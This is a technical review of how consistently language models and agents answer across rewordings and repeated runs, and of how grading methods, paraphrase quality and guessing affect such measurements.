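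The main score, family pass^4, measures whether a model gets a simple task right every time across a family of four closely related prompts. Each prompt is run four times, so a model needs sixteen right answers to pass a family. A weaker rule that counted only one answer per prompt wouldn't fit the results. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. With 4% of answers wrong and four answers per family, at most 16% of families could contain an error, but one of these models failed 19.5% of families.

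The top five models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, well below their 97% on a single attempt. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would have a family pass^4 of only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, and accuracies from 96% to 98% would give 52% to 72%. All five models scored above that range, between 80.5% and 92.4%, so their errors must be concentrated in a fairly small number of families. If a model got each family either always right or always wrong, its family pass^4 would equal its single-attempt accuracy.

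The type of task explains part of this clustering. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text faces fewer failures than they would expect from the overall score. Breaking down ordinary accuracy by category would have revealed the same weakness.

Faisal reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fails "nearly 8% of the time". That figure is the share of families Astra did not pass (7.6%), and one wrong answer is enough to fail a family. On single attempts, Astra was wrong at most about 4% of the time.

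Kelly and colleagues also report a "Family Reliability Gap", which is family pass@4 (the best case) minus family pass^4. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. For the 12 models they plot, family pass@4 was between 98.5% and 100%, so the gap is close to 100% minus family pass^4 and adds almost no information beyond it.

The scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the questions were chosen partly for having caused failures. A seed prompt qualified only if at least one of five models on a panel, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to judge that a failure would be shocking. The questions aren't necessarily hard for models, since one wrong answer in twenty attempts was enough. If every panel model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly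 each time, the question would still have met the wrong-answer requirement 46% of the time.

### Agents that repeat a task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, and the group had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions.

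Rabanser and colleagues computed twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources. Robustness covers how well an agent handles changes in instructions, tool faults and changes in data formats. Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its actual success, and safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They left safety out because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

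Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but this overall score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models did better on some components of the score, matching their confidence more closely to their success rate and breaking fewer rules, but they made little progress on consistency.

Most agents coped well when the testers made tools fail or renamed data fields, but some lost accuracy when the testers merely rephrased the instructions. In prompt robustness, the metric for the effect of rephrasing, gains on some tasks cancel out losses on others, so rephrasing probably changed the result on more tasks than the metric suggests.

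The low scores for outcome consistency look worse than they are. By the (2p − 1)² formula described earlier, an agent that succeeds in four out of five runs on every task scores only 0.36, although its accuracy is 80% and six of the ten possible pairs of runs on each task have the same outcome. (An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, so older figures may differ.)

Agents also work on the same task differently from run to run. They chose similar kinds of action each time but performed them in different orders, and the amount of text and computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. This variation matters when a company has to audit an agent's actions or predict its cost, but it doesn't mean the result was wrong. The group's online dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, repeats these results and adds that the same agent can have very different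 reliability scores on different benchmarks.

### Are larger models more stable?

The studies disagree about whether larger models are more consistent. Faghih and colleagues conclude that they are. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, even though calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with size.

Faghih and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen-3 in both a normal mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The table gives the mismatch rates in percent, with normal mode before the slash and thinking mode after it.

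| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 17.7 / 12.5 | 23.3 / 11.5 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 9.1 / 28.4 |
| 1.7B | 11.4 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 1.6 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 21.8 / 13.7 |
| 4B | 5.7 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.0 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 20.3 / 18.8 |
| 8B | 4.8 / 2.8 | 8.4 / 2.2 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 16.3 / 20.2 |
| 14B | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 2.9 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 16.3 / 19.2 |
| 32B | 4.1 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 2.1 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 15.0 / 20.5 |

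In normal mode, mismatches generally become rarer as models grow to 14 billion parameters, but the 32B model does slightly worse than the 14B model on three of the four benchmarks. The smallest model is a clear exception to the trend on SimpleQA, where it has the lowest mismatch rate because it left 90% of the original questions unattempted and usually did the same with the reworded ones.

Larger models are also more accurate, so the independent-error baseline predicts less disagreement for them. For two wordings with the same accuracy a, the baseline disagreement rate is 2a(1 − a). On GSM8K, Qwen-3 0.6B had an average accuracy of 58.3%, which gives a baseline of 0.49, and the observed rate was 0.23. The 32B model had an average accuracy of 88.9%, which gives a baseline of 0.20, and the observed rate was 0.09. The observed rate is a little under half the baseline in both cases.

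The same calculation for all 13 models on GSM8K, and for Qwen-3 in thinking mode, gives ratios between 0.42 and 0.49. The more stable models were therefore about as stable as you would expect from their higher accuracy. On MATH-500, there is some evidence that scale improves stability beyond this, as the ratio is 0.26 to 0.31 for the three smaller Qwen-3 models and 0.14 to 0.23 for the three larger ones. But that sample has only about 140 problems, and the published rates are rounded to two decimals.

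Rabanser and colleagues suggest that smaller agents are more consistent because larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Another possible explanation is the way consistency is scored. An agent that succeeds in one run out of ten on every task gets an outcome consistency of 0.64, the same as one that succeeds in nine out of ten, while an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0. A model's consistency score can therefore fall when its accuracy improves from poor to middling.

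The settings may also have contributed. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so those ran with their default settings. If those defaults add randomness, and the larger models are more often reasoning models, the comparison by size would favour the smaller ones.

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) also report a model that was consistent despite low accuracy. They tested nine open models, from 7 to 405 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice benchmarks and a set of mathematics problems. They varied the instructions, the order of the answer options and the random seed used when sampling answers. Qwen-2 7B, the smallest model tested, had low accuracy, but 92.5% of its answer pairs matched across five seeds on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, compared with 83.3% for Llama-3.1 405B.

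Across their tests, Nalbandyan and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency rise together but that size alone predicts neither well. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 70B each gave matching answers on 74% of pairs. Like Faghih and colleagues, they also found that a model's accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change. Changing the seed moved the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro by only 2.3 points, but the model gave the same answer under all five seeds on just 37.9% of questions. Consistency also fell sharply with difficulty, from 85% of predictions being the same across seeds on the easiest level of the mathematics problems to 29.6% on the hardest.

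In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 multiple-choice medical questions and 1,761 clinician-approved rewordings of them. On average, rewording changed a model's answer in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. For 15% to 37% of questions, models answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly.

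Both ends of that range come from MedQA. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the fewest questions with mixed results, but its accuracy was 29%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A hospital that chose a model by this measure alone would therefore get one that was wrong on most questions. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the most questions with mixed results and was also the most accurate model, at 72%.

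Alkaeed and colleagues found that models were most sensitive to a change in how the question was framed and to the replacement of clinical terms with everyday language. Expanding abbreviations or switching to the passive voice had less effect. Compression also affected stability. When the researchers stored model weights in 4 bits to save memory, Llama-3.1 8B had mixed results on 20.2% of questions from the DiagnosisQA benchmark, compared with 12.1% at full precision. But Qwen2.5-7B was more stable when compressed, with mixed results on 18% of MedQA questions, compared with 25% at full precision.

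The boldest claim about model size, that larger models are more fragile, has the least evidence. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) base it on tests of seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems. They presented each problem in eight forms, including the original and a "contrastive" version that adds potentially misleading material and, by their own account, doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. They call a response stable if its similarity to a reference solution changes by less than 0.05. They compute this similarity from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and two solutions can have similar embeddings even if their final answers differ.

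By this measure, Qwen3-30B was stable in 79.6% of cases and the larger Qwen3-235B in 69.7%, a difference of 15 cases out of 152. In the Hermes family, the larger model was more stable, with 67.1% for the 405B model and 50.7% for the 70B model. But the smaller Hermes model did better on the average size of the change in similarity, which de Zarzà and colleagues also report. Their results support the claim that size doesn't reliably predict stability, but not the stronger claim that larger models are generally more fragile.

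### Does added reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering affects consistency more clearly than model size does, at least on problems that a model can work out. Thinking mode lowered the mismatch rate of every Qwen-3 model on GSM8K, MATH-500 and TruthfulQA. On MATH-500, the 1.7B model's mismatch rate fell from 11.9% to 1.6%, while its accuracy on the original wordings rose from 80.7% to 98.4%.

On SimpleQA, thinking raised the mismatch rate in four of the six sizes. Accuracy improved only for the smallest model, from 0.0% to 0.7%. Thinking probably helped so little because a model can't work out an obscure fact it never learned. But it did change how often the models tried to answer. The 0.6B model left 90% of questions unattempted in normal mode and 38% when thinking, which gave it far more opportunities to answer one wording and decline another. Its mismatch rate rose from 9.1% to 28.4%.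 The 14B and 32B models declined more often when thinking, and their mismatch rates also rose. The two modes don't cover exactly the same questions, so the smaller differences may be partly due to the questions included.

Kelly and colleagues found a similar limit with images. More reasoning when answering improved results on text and symbolic tasks far more than on visual ones, where most of the remaining errors occur.

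Rabanser and colleagues report that, as agents, reasoning models are generally more reliable than other models, even though the testers couldn't set their temperature to zero. But their reliability rose less than their accuracy. They point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if its actions take effect without review.

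## How much of the instability comes from the test itself?

Rewording a prompt may lead a model to give the same answer in a different form, and a grading program that expects one form will then mark a right answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier papers, where measured performance changed with wording or formatting that should not matter.

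They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used 12 templates that put the same question inside different instructions. One multiple-choice template labels the options A to D and asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Another numbers the options 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:".

Hua and colleagues then graded the models in two ways. The first used fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, they used likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as its choice. The model never writes an answer. If the prompt tells the model to begin with "I have chosen option", a bare letter is an unlikely continuation, even if the model would go on to pick the right letter. For NarrativeQA, a set of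 questions about stories, the rule counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned half marks when the key had "50 years". The second used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the right answer and the model's written reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer.

The choice of grader mattered a great deal on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. Under likelihood scoring, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so with the worst template, likelihood scoring made the model look no better than chance.

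The models' rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues compared the rankings under each pair of templates using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Rules can work well if they recognise equivalent answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based grader simplifies algebraic expressions before comparing them, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either the rules or the judge. The problem also affected an older model, Llama-2 7B, for which switching to the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

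### Stable averages, unstable answers

The results are weaker on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge raised the rank correlation for the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues' main figure for GPQA is 0.90, but it includes the three commercial models. If those models stay at the top under every template, they raise the correlation even if the weaker models often change places.

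Hua and colleagues also had three students grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the 300 questions. This share was highest on SimpleQA, at 88%, and lowest on GPQA, at 52%, where the students graded Gemma-2's answers.

They take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but mixed verdicts on more than a quarter of questions are not a minimal effect. The agreement is still far above what independent errors would give. With 90% accuracy and independent errors, Gemma-2 would get the same verdict under all 12 templates on only 29% of ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 86% in the sample.

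Different wrong answers can also receive identical verdicts. The SimpleQA answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, and Faghih and colleagues put its accuracy on that benchmark at about 16%, so most of the identical verdicts on its answers are probably repeated failures.

The standard deviation of accuracy can be tiny even when many questions have mixed verdicts, because gains and losses can cancel, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. On a 1,000-question benchmark, a standard deviation of 0.005 amounts to five questions, but 140 could still have mixed verdicts, the same share (14%) as in the ARC-Challenge sample.

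Hua and colleagues showed that bad grading produced some of the most dramatic swings in accuracy and rank. But they reworded only the instructions, not the questions, and did not show that individual answers are stable. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions and used graders that already accepted different forms of the same answer, so rigid matching can't explain most of the flips they found. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Brittlebench* that models are brittle. They report that meaning-preserving changes to the input lower benchmark scores by up to about 21% and account for up to half of the variance in performance. Both figures are maxima, so the typical effect may be much smaller.

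### Paraphrases that change the question

Better grading doesn't help if the paraphrases are faulty. One benchmark question asks which two terms describe weather, and one of its options is "wind direction and amount of erosion". In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026), the paraphrasing model turned this option into "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The new version keeps the facts but no longer consists of two terms, and both people who checked it objected.

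A clearer case comes from *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a paper on guard models, which screen text for harmful content. One of its paraphrase pairs is "I cannot assist with that." and "Let's move on to another topic." The guard model LLaMA Guard 3 scored the first 0.96 and the second 0.72. A refusal and a change of subject don't mean the same thing, so the difference is not a failure of semantic consistency, though a good guard model should arguably score the two replies alike because both are harmless.

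Small rates of drift add up when a test uses many paraphrases. In the first study by Faghih and colleagues, human annotators did not accept 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases. If all of these had drifted in meaning and were spread at random, about half of the paraphrase sets would contain at least one faulty rewording. With the stricter filter, which added GPT-5 as a second judge, the share would be about 16%. A faulty paraphrase doesn't always change the answer, but a single changed answer is enough to lower strict accuracy.

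Faghih and colleagues report that stricter filtering left their conclusions unchanged. This is reassuring mainly for the mismatch rate, because one bad paraphrase can rarely overturn a majority vote but can change strict accuracy.

A paraphrase can also keep a question's meaning but make it harder. For example, a word problem that gives its numbers in a confusing order may ask the same thing as the original, but people would make more mistakes on it too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which covers automatic paraphrases of nearly 54,000 benchmark questions, therefore requires a rewording to preserve both the question's intent and the reasoning needed to answer it. Testing people on the same paraphrases would help show whether a model's errors come from its own weakness or from a harder question.

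### Judges that make mistakes

Replacing fixed rules with an LLM judge adds a new source of error. Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with their human graders overall (κ = 0.92). On NarrativeQA, κ was only 0.67, but the human graders agreed with each other about as poorly there (0.69), so many of the answers were probably borderline.

Even rare grading errors can make many questions look unstable, because each question gets many verdicts. If a judge misgraded 2% of a perfectly stable model's answers at random, 21.5% of questions would get at least one wrong verdict over 12 templates and look unstable. Human graders make mistakes too, so the 27% of questions with mixed verdicts in the students' sample may be somewhat too high. Mistakes are a less likely explanation on GPQA, where the students agreed with each other very well (κ of 0.91) and the instability was greatest.

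The choice of judge can change the measured sensitivity. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.020 across templates when the model graded its own answers, and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded them. For the other six models, the two judges gave nearly the same results.

Judges are also sensitive to wording. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers wrote a grading prompt and had Claude 3 Opus paraphrase it four times. Human annotators thought the prompts set the same evaluation task, but the judges' verdicts showed low agreement from one prompt to another. A tester should therefore keep the grading prompt fixed and check the judge's verdicts against human ones. Giving the judge the right answer, as Hua and colleagues did, also makes grading easier.

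### Instability without any rewording

If a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, the instability measured by a paraphrase test will include that variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in its outputs. A tester who takes only one sample per prompt can't separate this noise from the effect of the prompt, and may overestimate that effect.

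Greedy decoding is the usual remedy. Flouro and Chadwick write that it removes sampling noise entirely, which is true in theory but not quite in practice. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group as *Same Question, Different Answers*, repeated identical prompts with greedy decoding and found that 0.2% to 4.9% of pairs still differed in correctness. The paper attributes this to the software that runs the models, which doesn't always produce exactly the same text. When the wording changed, up to 16.4% of pairs differed.

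The same paper contains the most direct comparison of the effects of rewording and sampling noise. Four models answered 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K in seven wordings each, with five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness significantly more often than repeated answers to one wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of questions right, so its answers could rarely disagree in correctness.

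Noise still accounted for a substantial part of the disagreement. Qwen-3 8B's answers on TruthfulQA disagreed in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording, so more than a third of the disagreement would have occurred without any paraphrase. But repeating one prompt also overstates reliability for users who phrase things differently. When Faghih and colleagues spread five attempts over five wordings, the chance that all five succeeded was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower than with five attempts at a single wording.

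Noise can be a much smaller part of the total instability in other settings. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. Across ten identical calls for each of 300 cases, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction.

Some recent models show almost no instability on a simple task, whether the prompt is repeated or reworded. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens of play currency and a 50% chance of 20, then estimated the sure payment that each model treated as equal to the gamble. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this value had a standard deviation of at most 0.034 tokens when the prompt was repeated, and it varied by at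 most 0.004 tokens across 37 rewordings of the same information.

Claude Opus 5 was less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.31 under repetition and a range of 0.86 across rewordings. (It is described in the paper's text as the most stable of the four, but larger values in the paper's table mean more variation.) A range and a standard deviation aren't comparable, so we can't tell from these figures how much of its variation is noise. The ranges also leave out the fifth of rewordings that varied most, so an occasional wording could still change the choice even when the range is near zero.

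Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable on this task because they calculate the expected payoff. That stability may therefore not carry over to questions that depend on memory.

### Multiple-choice scoring and familiar phrases

Likelihood scoring has another weakness even when the instructions stay the same, because the probability a model gives an option depends on how common its wording is as well as on whether it is right. In one ARC-Easy question about identifying a mineral, the right answer is "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". A small model gave this a log-likelihood of −28.9, where values closer to zero mean more probable, and preferred the wrong option "Weigh the mineral", at −11.6. Changing the right answer to "Streak test", the usual name for the procedure, raised its log-likelihood to −10.6, and the model preferred it.

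Janeiro and colleagues propose a remedy called ParaEval. They give every option up to five paraphrases, score each option by its most probable version, and take the highest-scoring option as the model's answer.

To test it, they trained two English models with 1 billion parameters from scratch, one on an ordinary English corpus and the other on the same corpus after translation into Spanish and back. The two should have nearly the same knowledge but different habits of phrasing. On HellaSwag, a set of everyday scenes to complete, standard scoring gave them 44.5% and 40.1%, while ParaEval gave them 41.5% and 42.7%. On ARC-Easy, ParaEval reduced the gap from 2.3 points to 0.1. The comparison depends on translation preserving the content, which it does only approximately.

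ParaEval also removes correct answers that a model got because of phrasing. One question asks what happens to the speed of something at depth, and the small model scored the correct "They slow down" higher than "They speed up". With the best paraphrases, the options became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", and the model scored the wrong one very slightly higher. On ARC-Easy, 102 of the English model's answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

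One of their experiments shows that wording affects the score, but not that the model knew the answers. When they reworded only the correct option, accuracy rose sharply, and they conclude that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the small English model went from 33.3% to 62.5%. But the correct option then had up to six chances to score well, while each of the three wrong options had only one. With six versions and random scores, the correct option would win six times out of nine, or 67%. ParaEval avoids this bias by rewording all the options.

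The effect persists in open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, though ParaEval removed only 14% to 32% of the gap between their English and Spanish scores. These models weren't trained on matched English and Spanish data, so much of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in ability. The fault affects benchmarks that score fixed options by likelihood, and it doesn't explain instability in answers that a model writes itself.

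### Should paraphrases be equally probable?

Some researchers go further and compare the probabilities a model gives to whole sentences. The basic measure is negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For a text of T tokens,

NLL = −(1/T) × the sum of log P(token | the tokens before it)

A lower NLL means the text was easier for the model to predict. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the NLL. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) argues that if such measures captured meaning, paraphrases should get roughly the same value. The study took about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions, and counted a sentence as inconsistent if its English value fell between the German ones. With separate models for each language, 47% of the sentences were inconsistent.

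The choice of German version could determine whether German looked easier or harder than English. The average NLL was 6.91 for English and between 6.43 and 6.64 for the four original German sets. Taking the easiest German version of each sentence gave an average of 5.89, and taking the hardest gave 7.23.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) replies that paraphrases often carry different amounts of information, so nobody should expect them to have equal probabilities. "Do you know how to play chess?" asks about knowledge of the rules, while "Can you play chess?" may also ask whether someone has a board or is free to play. The paper repeated the comparison with only the two independent German translations, without the deliberate paraphrases, and summed the log-likelihoods instead of averaging them per token. With about 500 sentences or more, English was then easier to predict than German whichever translations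 were used. The paper concedes that the paraphrases could have changed this result.

The objection is sound, even for perfect synonyms. A good language model should give a rare phrasing a lower probability than a common one. Poelman and de Lhoneux largely agree, since they conclude that these measures depend on form even when the meaning is the same.

This problem affects any consistency measure that treats unequal probabilities as a fault, including comparisons of NLL or perplexity across paraphrases. Likelihood scoring of answer options has a related problem, because it compares probabilities that partly reflect phrasing. A test that asks a question in two wordings and compares the written answers requires only that the wordings have the same correct answer, not that they be equally probable. The chess questions would be a faulty pair for such a test, because someone who knows the rules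 but has no board could truthfully answer yes to one and no to the other.

### Controls for a sound test

Four controls deal with most of these faults:

- **Repeats of the identical prompt.** The tester runs each wording several times with the same settings, even under greedy decoding, and reports disagreement between repeats next to disagreement between wordings.
- **Human-checked equivalence.** People check at least a sample of the paraphrases, and the tester works out how many whole sets could contain a faulty one. Generating equivalent questions by rule, as Jiang and Zhai did with "in front of" and "behind", is safer where the task allows it.
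- **Meaning-based grading.** The grader accepts any form of the right answer, and the tester checks its verdicts against human ones.
- **Results for single questions.** The tester reports how often individual verdicts change, as well as averages and rankings.

The table shows how four studies of written or yes/no answers compare.

| Study | Repeats | Equivalence | Grading | Single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
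| Hua and colleagues | None reported | No human check reported | LLM judge, checked by people | 300, graded by people |
| Faghih and colleagues, *Same Question, Different Answers* | Greedy decoding instead | People checked about 1,250 pairs | Judges or normalised numbers | All |
| Faghih and colleagues, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* | Five samples per wording for 402 questions | People checked 1,072 pairs | Judges or symbolic checks | All |
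| Jiang and Zhai | Original prompt only | Built by rule | Yes/no answers | All pairs |

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Annotators agreed with its equivalence checks on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, on the same three benchmarks where rewording caused more disagreement than repetition. Faulty paraphrases could explain some of that extra disagreement, but they would need to have a very large effect to produce the gap between 6.6% and 17.2%.

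## Do consistency tests uncover abilities that accuracy understates?

A model that misses a question in one wording but gets it right in another may know the answer and fail to produce it under the first wording. Faghih and colleagues draw this conclusion from their results. They use best-case accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording, to estimate the upper limit of its latent knowledge.

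Best-case accuracy is often far above ordinary accuracy. Faghih and colleagues write that, in some cases, a model has the knowledge to answer an additional 30% of questions. The largest gain in their tables is 27.3 points, for Qwen-3 4B on TruthfulQA, or about 28 if the original wording counts as one of the tries. The table shows this result and five others, in percent. For the questions a model missed in the original wording, the last two columns show the share it got right in at least one rewording and the share for which "correct" was the most common verdict across all wordings.

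| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Best case | Missed, then right at least once | Missed, then right by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 49.2 | 20.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 31.0 | 16.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 85.7 | 44.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-3 4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 80.6 | 94.4 | 74.4 | 36.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 49.2 | 72.0 | 44.8 | 25.4 |

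Faghih and colleagues take a single right answer as strong evidence that a model has the knowledge, though not that it can use it reliably. They reason that a lucky guess is very unlikely when there are so many possible answers. For example, a model that knew only that the capital of France is a city would still have thousands of cities to choose from.

### How far luck can go

Models rarely have to guess among thousands of equally likely answers. A model that knows only that something happened in the 1970s has a 10% chance of naming the right year, and each rewording gives it another try. In five independent tries, its chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This is the pass@k formula, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses to analyse repeated attempts at reasoning problems. The model's best-case accuracy on such dates would therefore be about 41%, even though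 it knows only the decade. Some questions are even easier to guess. One in TruthfulQA asks for cities that get less rainfall than Boston, and many cities do.

A model may give the same wrong answer to every rewording of a question, so rewordings are not independent tries. Still, a little luck could produce the published gains. GPT-4.1 missed about 642 SimpleQA questions in the original wording and got about 131 of them right in at least one rewording. If each question had eight rewordings and the tries were independent, a 2.8% chance of a lucky correct answer on each rewording would be enough to produce that result.

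But luck at that rate can't explain all the right answers. It would produce two or more right answers on only about 13 of the missed questions, and a majority on almost none, yet "correct" was the most common verdict on 46 of them. GPT-4.1 probably knew most of those 46 answers. Many of the other 85 or so, where "correct" was not the most common verdict, could be lucky guesses.

Under the majority standard, models also lose credit for some questions they answered correctly in the original wording. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's 45 losses almost cancelled its 46 gains. Across the 13 models and four benchmarks, accuracy by majority vote was lower than accuracy on the original wording in 39 of 52 cases, and more than 3 points higher in only two. If knowing a fact means getting it right in most wordings, ordinary accuracy doesn't understate how much these models know, though it gives the wrong result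 for some individual questions.

GPT-4o's gain on SimpleQA may have another cause. It declined to answer 56% of the questions in their original wording, so some of the answers it gave after rewording may be ones it had withheld before. Grading errors can also inflate best-case accuracy, because one wrongly accepted answer is enough for a question to count as correct.

### Telling knowledge from luck

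Researchers who train models to reason have the same problem with pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that the metric fails to separate capability from chance when k is large, especially in mathematics, where many answers are numbers from a small range. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts because flawed reasoning can reach the right answer by luck, given enough attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice tests, where a model can cover most of the options by guessing.

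One remedy is a guessing baseline, an estimate of how often a model would be right without knowing the answer. For example, Elazar and colleagues scored a baseline on ParaRel that gives the most common answer. Such a baseline also accounts for lucky guesses that a model repeats in every wording, which a majority vote would count as knowledge.

Another check is to hold out one wording. A tester takes the questions that a model got right in at least one of five wordings and asks each in a sixth. If the right answers were lucky guesses with a 10% chance of success, the model should get only about 10% of the new versions right. If it knows the answers but sometimes fails to retrieve them, it should do much better.

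The published averages allow a rough version of this test. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 25.0% of questions correctly in every wording and 49.2% in at least one, so its results were mixed on 24.2%. Its average accuracy across wordings was 37.4%, which means it was right in about half the wordings of the mixed questions. Qwen-3 8B was right in only about 30% of the wordings of its mixed questions. Accuracy on a new wording of these questions would be somewhat lower, because a question needed at least one right answer to count as mixed. Even so, GPT-4.1's share is too high to be explained by luck alone.

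For problems that require reasoning, a tester can also check whether the reasoning is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) does this with CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. If three of a model's ten attempts at a problem reach the right answer, but only one of those three has sound reasoning, its pass@5 is 0.92 and its CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50. This check is less useful for factual recall, where there may be no reasoning to inspect.

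### Does self-paraphrasing help?

If models often store an answer but fail to retrieve it, seeing the question in several wordings at once should help. Faghih and colleagues tested this on a subset of SimpleQA. They prompted the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give a single answer or say that it didn't know.

They report that this "self-paraphrasing" improved performance for six of seven models because those models gave more correct answers. The table adds the share of attempted questions each model got right, calculated from their figures. All values are percentages, with ordinary prompting before the arrow and self-paraphrasing after it.

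| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 45 → 49 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 9 → 10 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 21 → 16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 5 → 5 |

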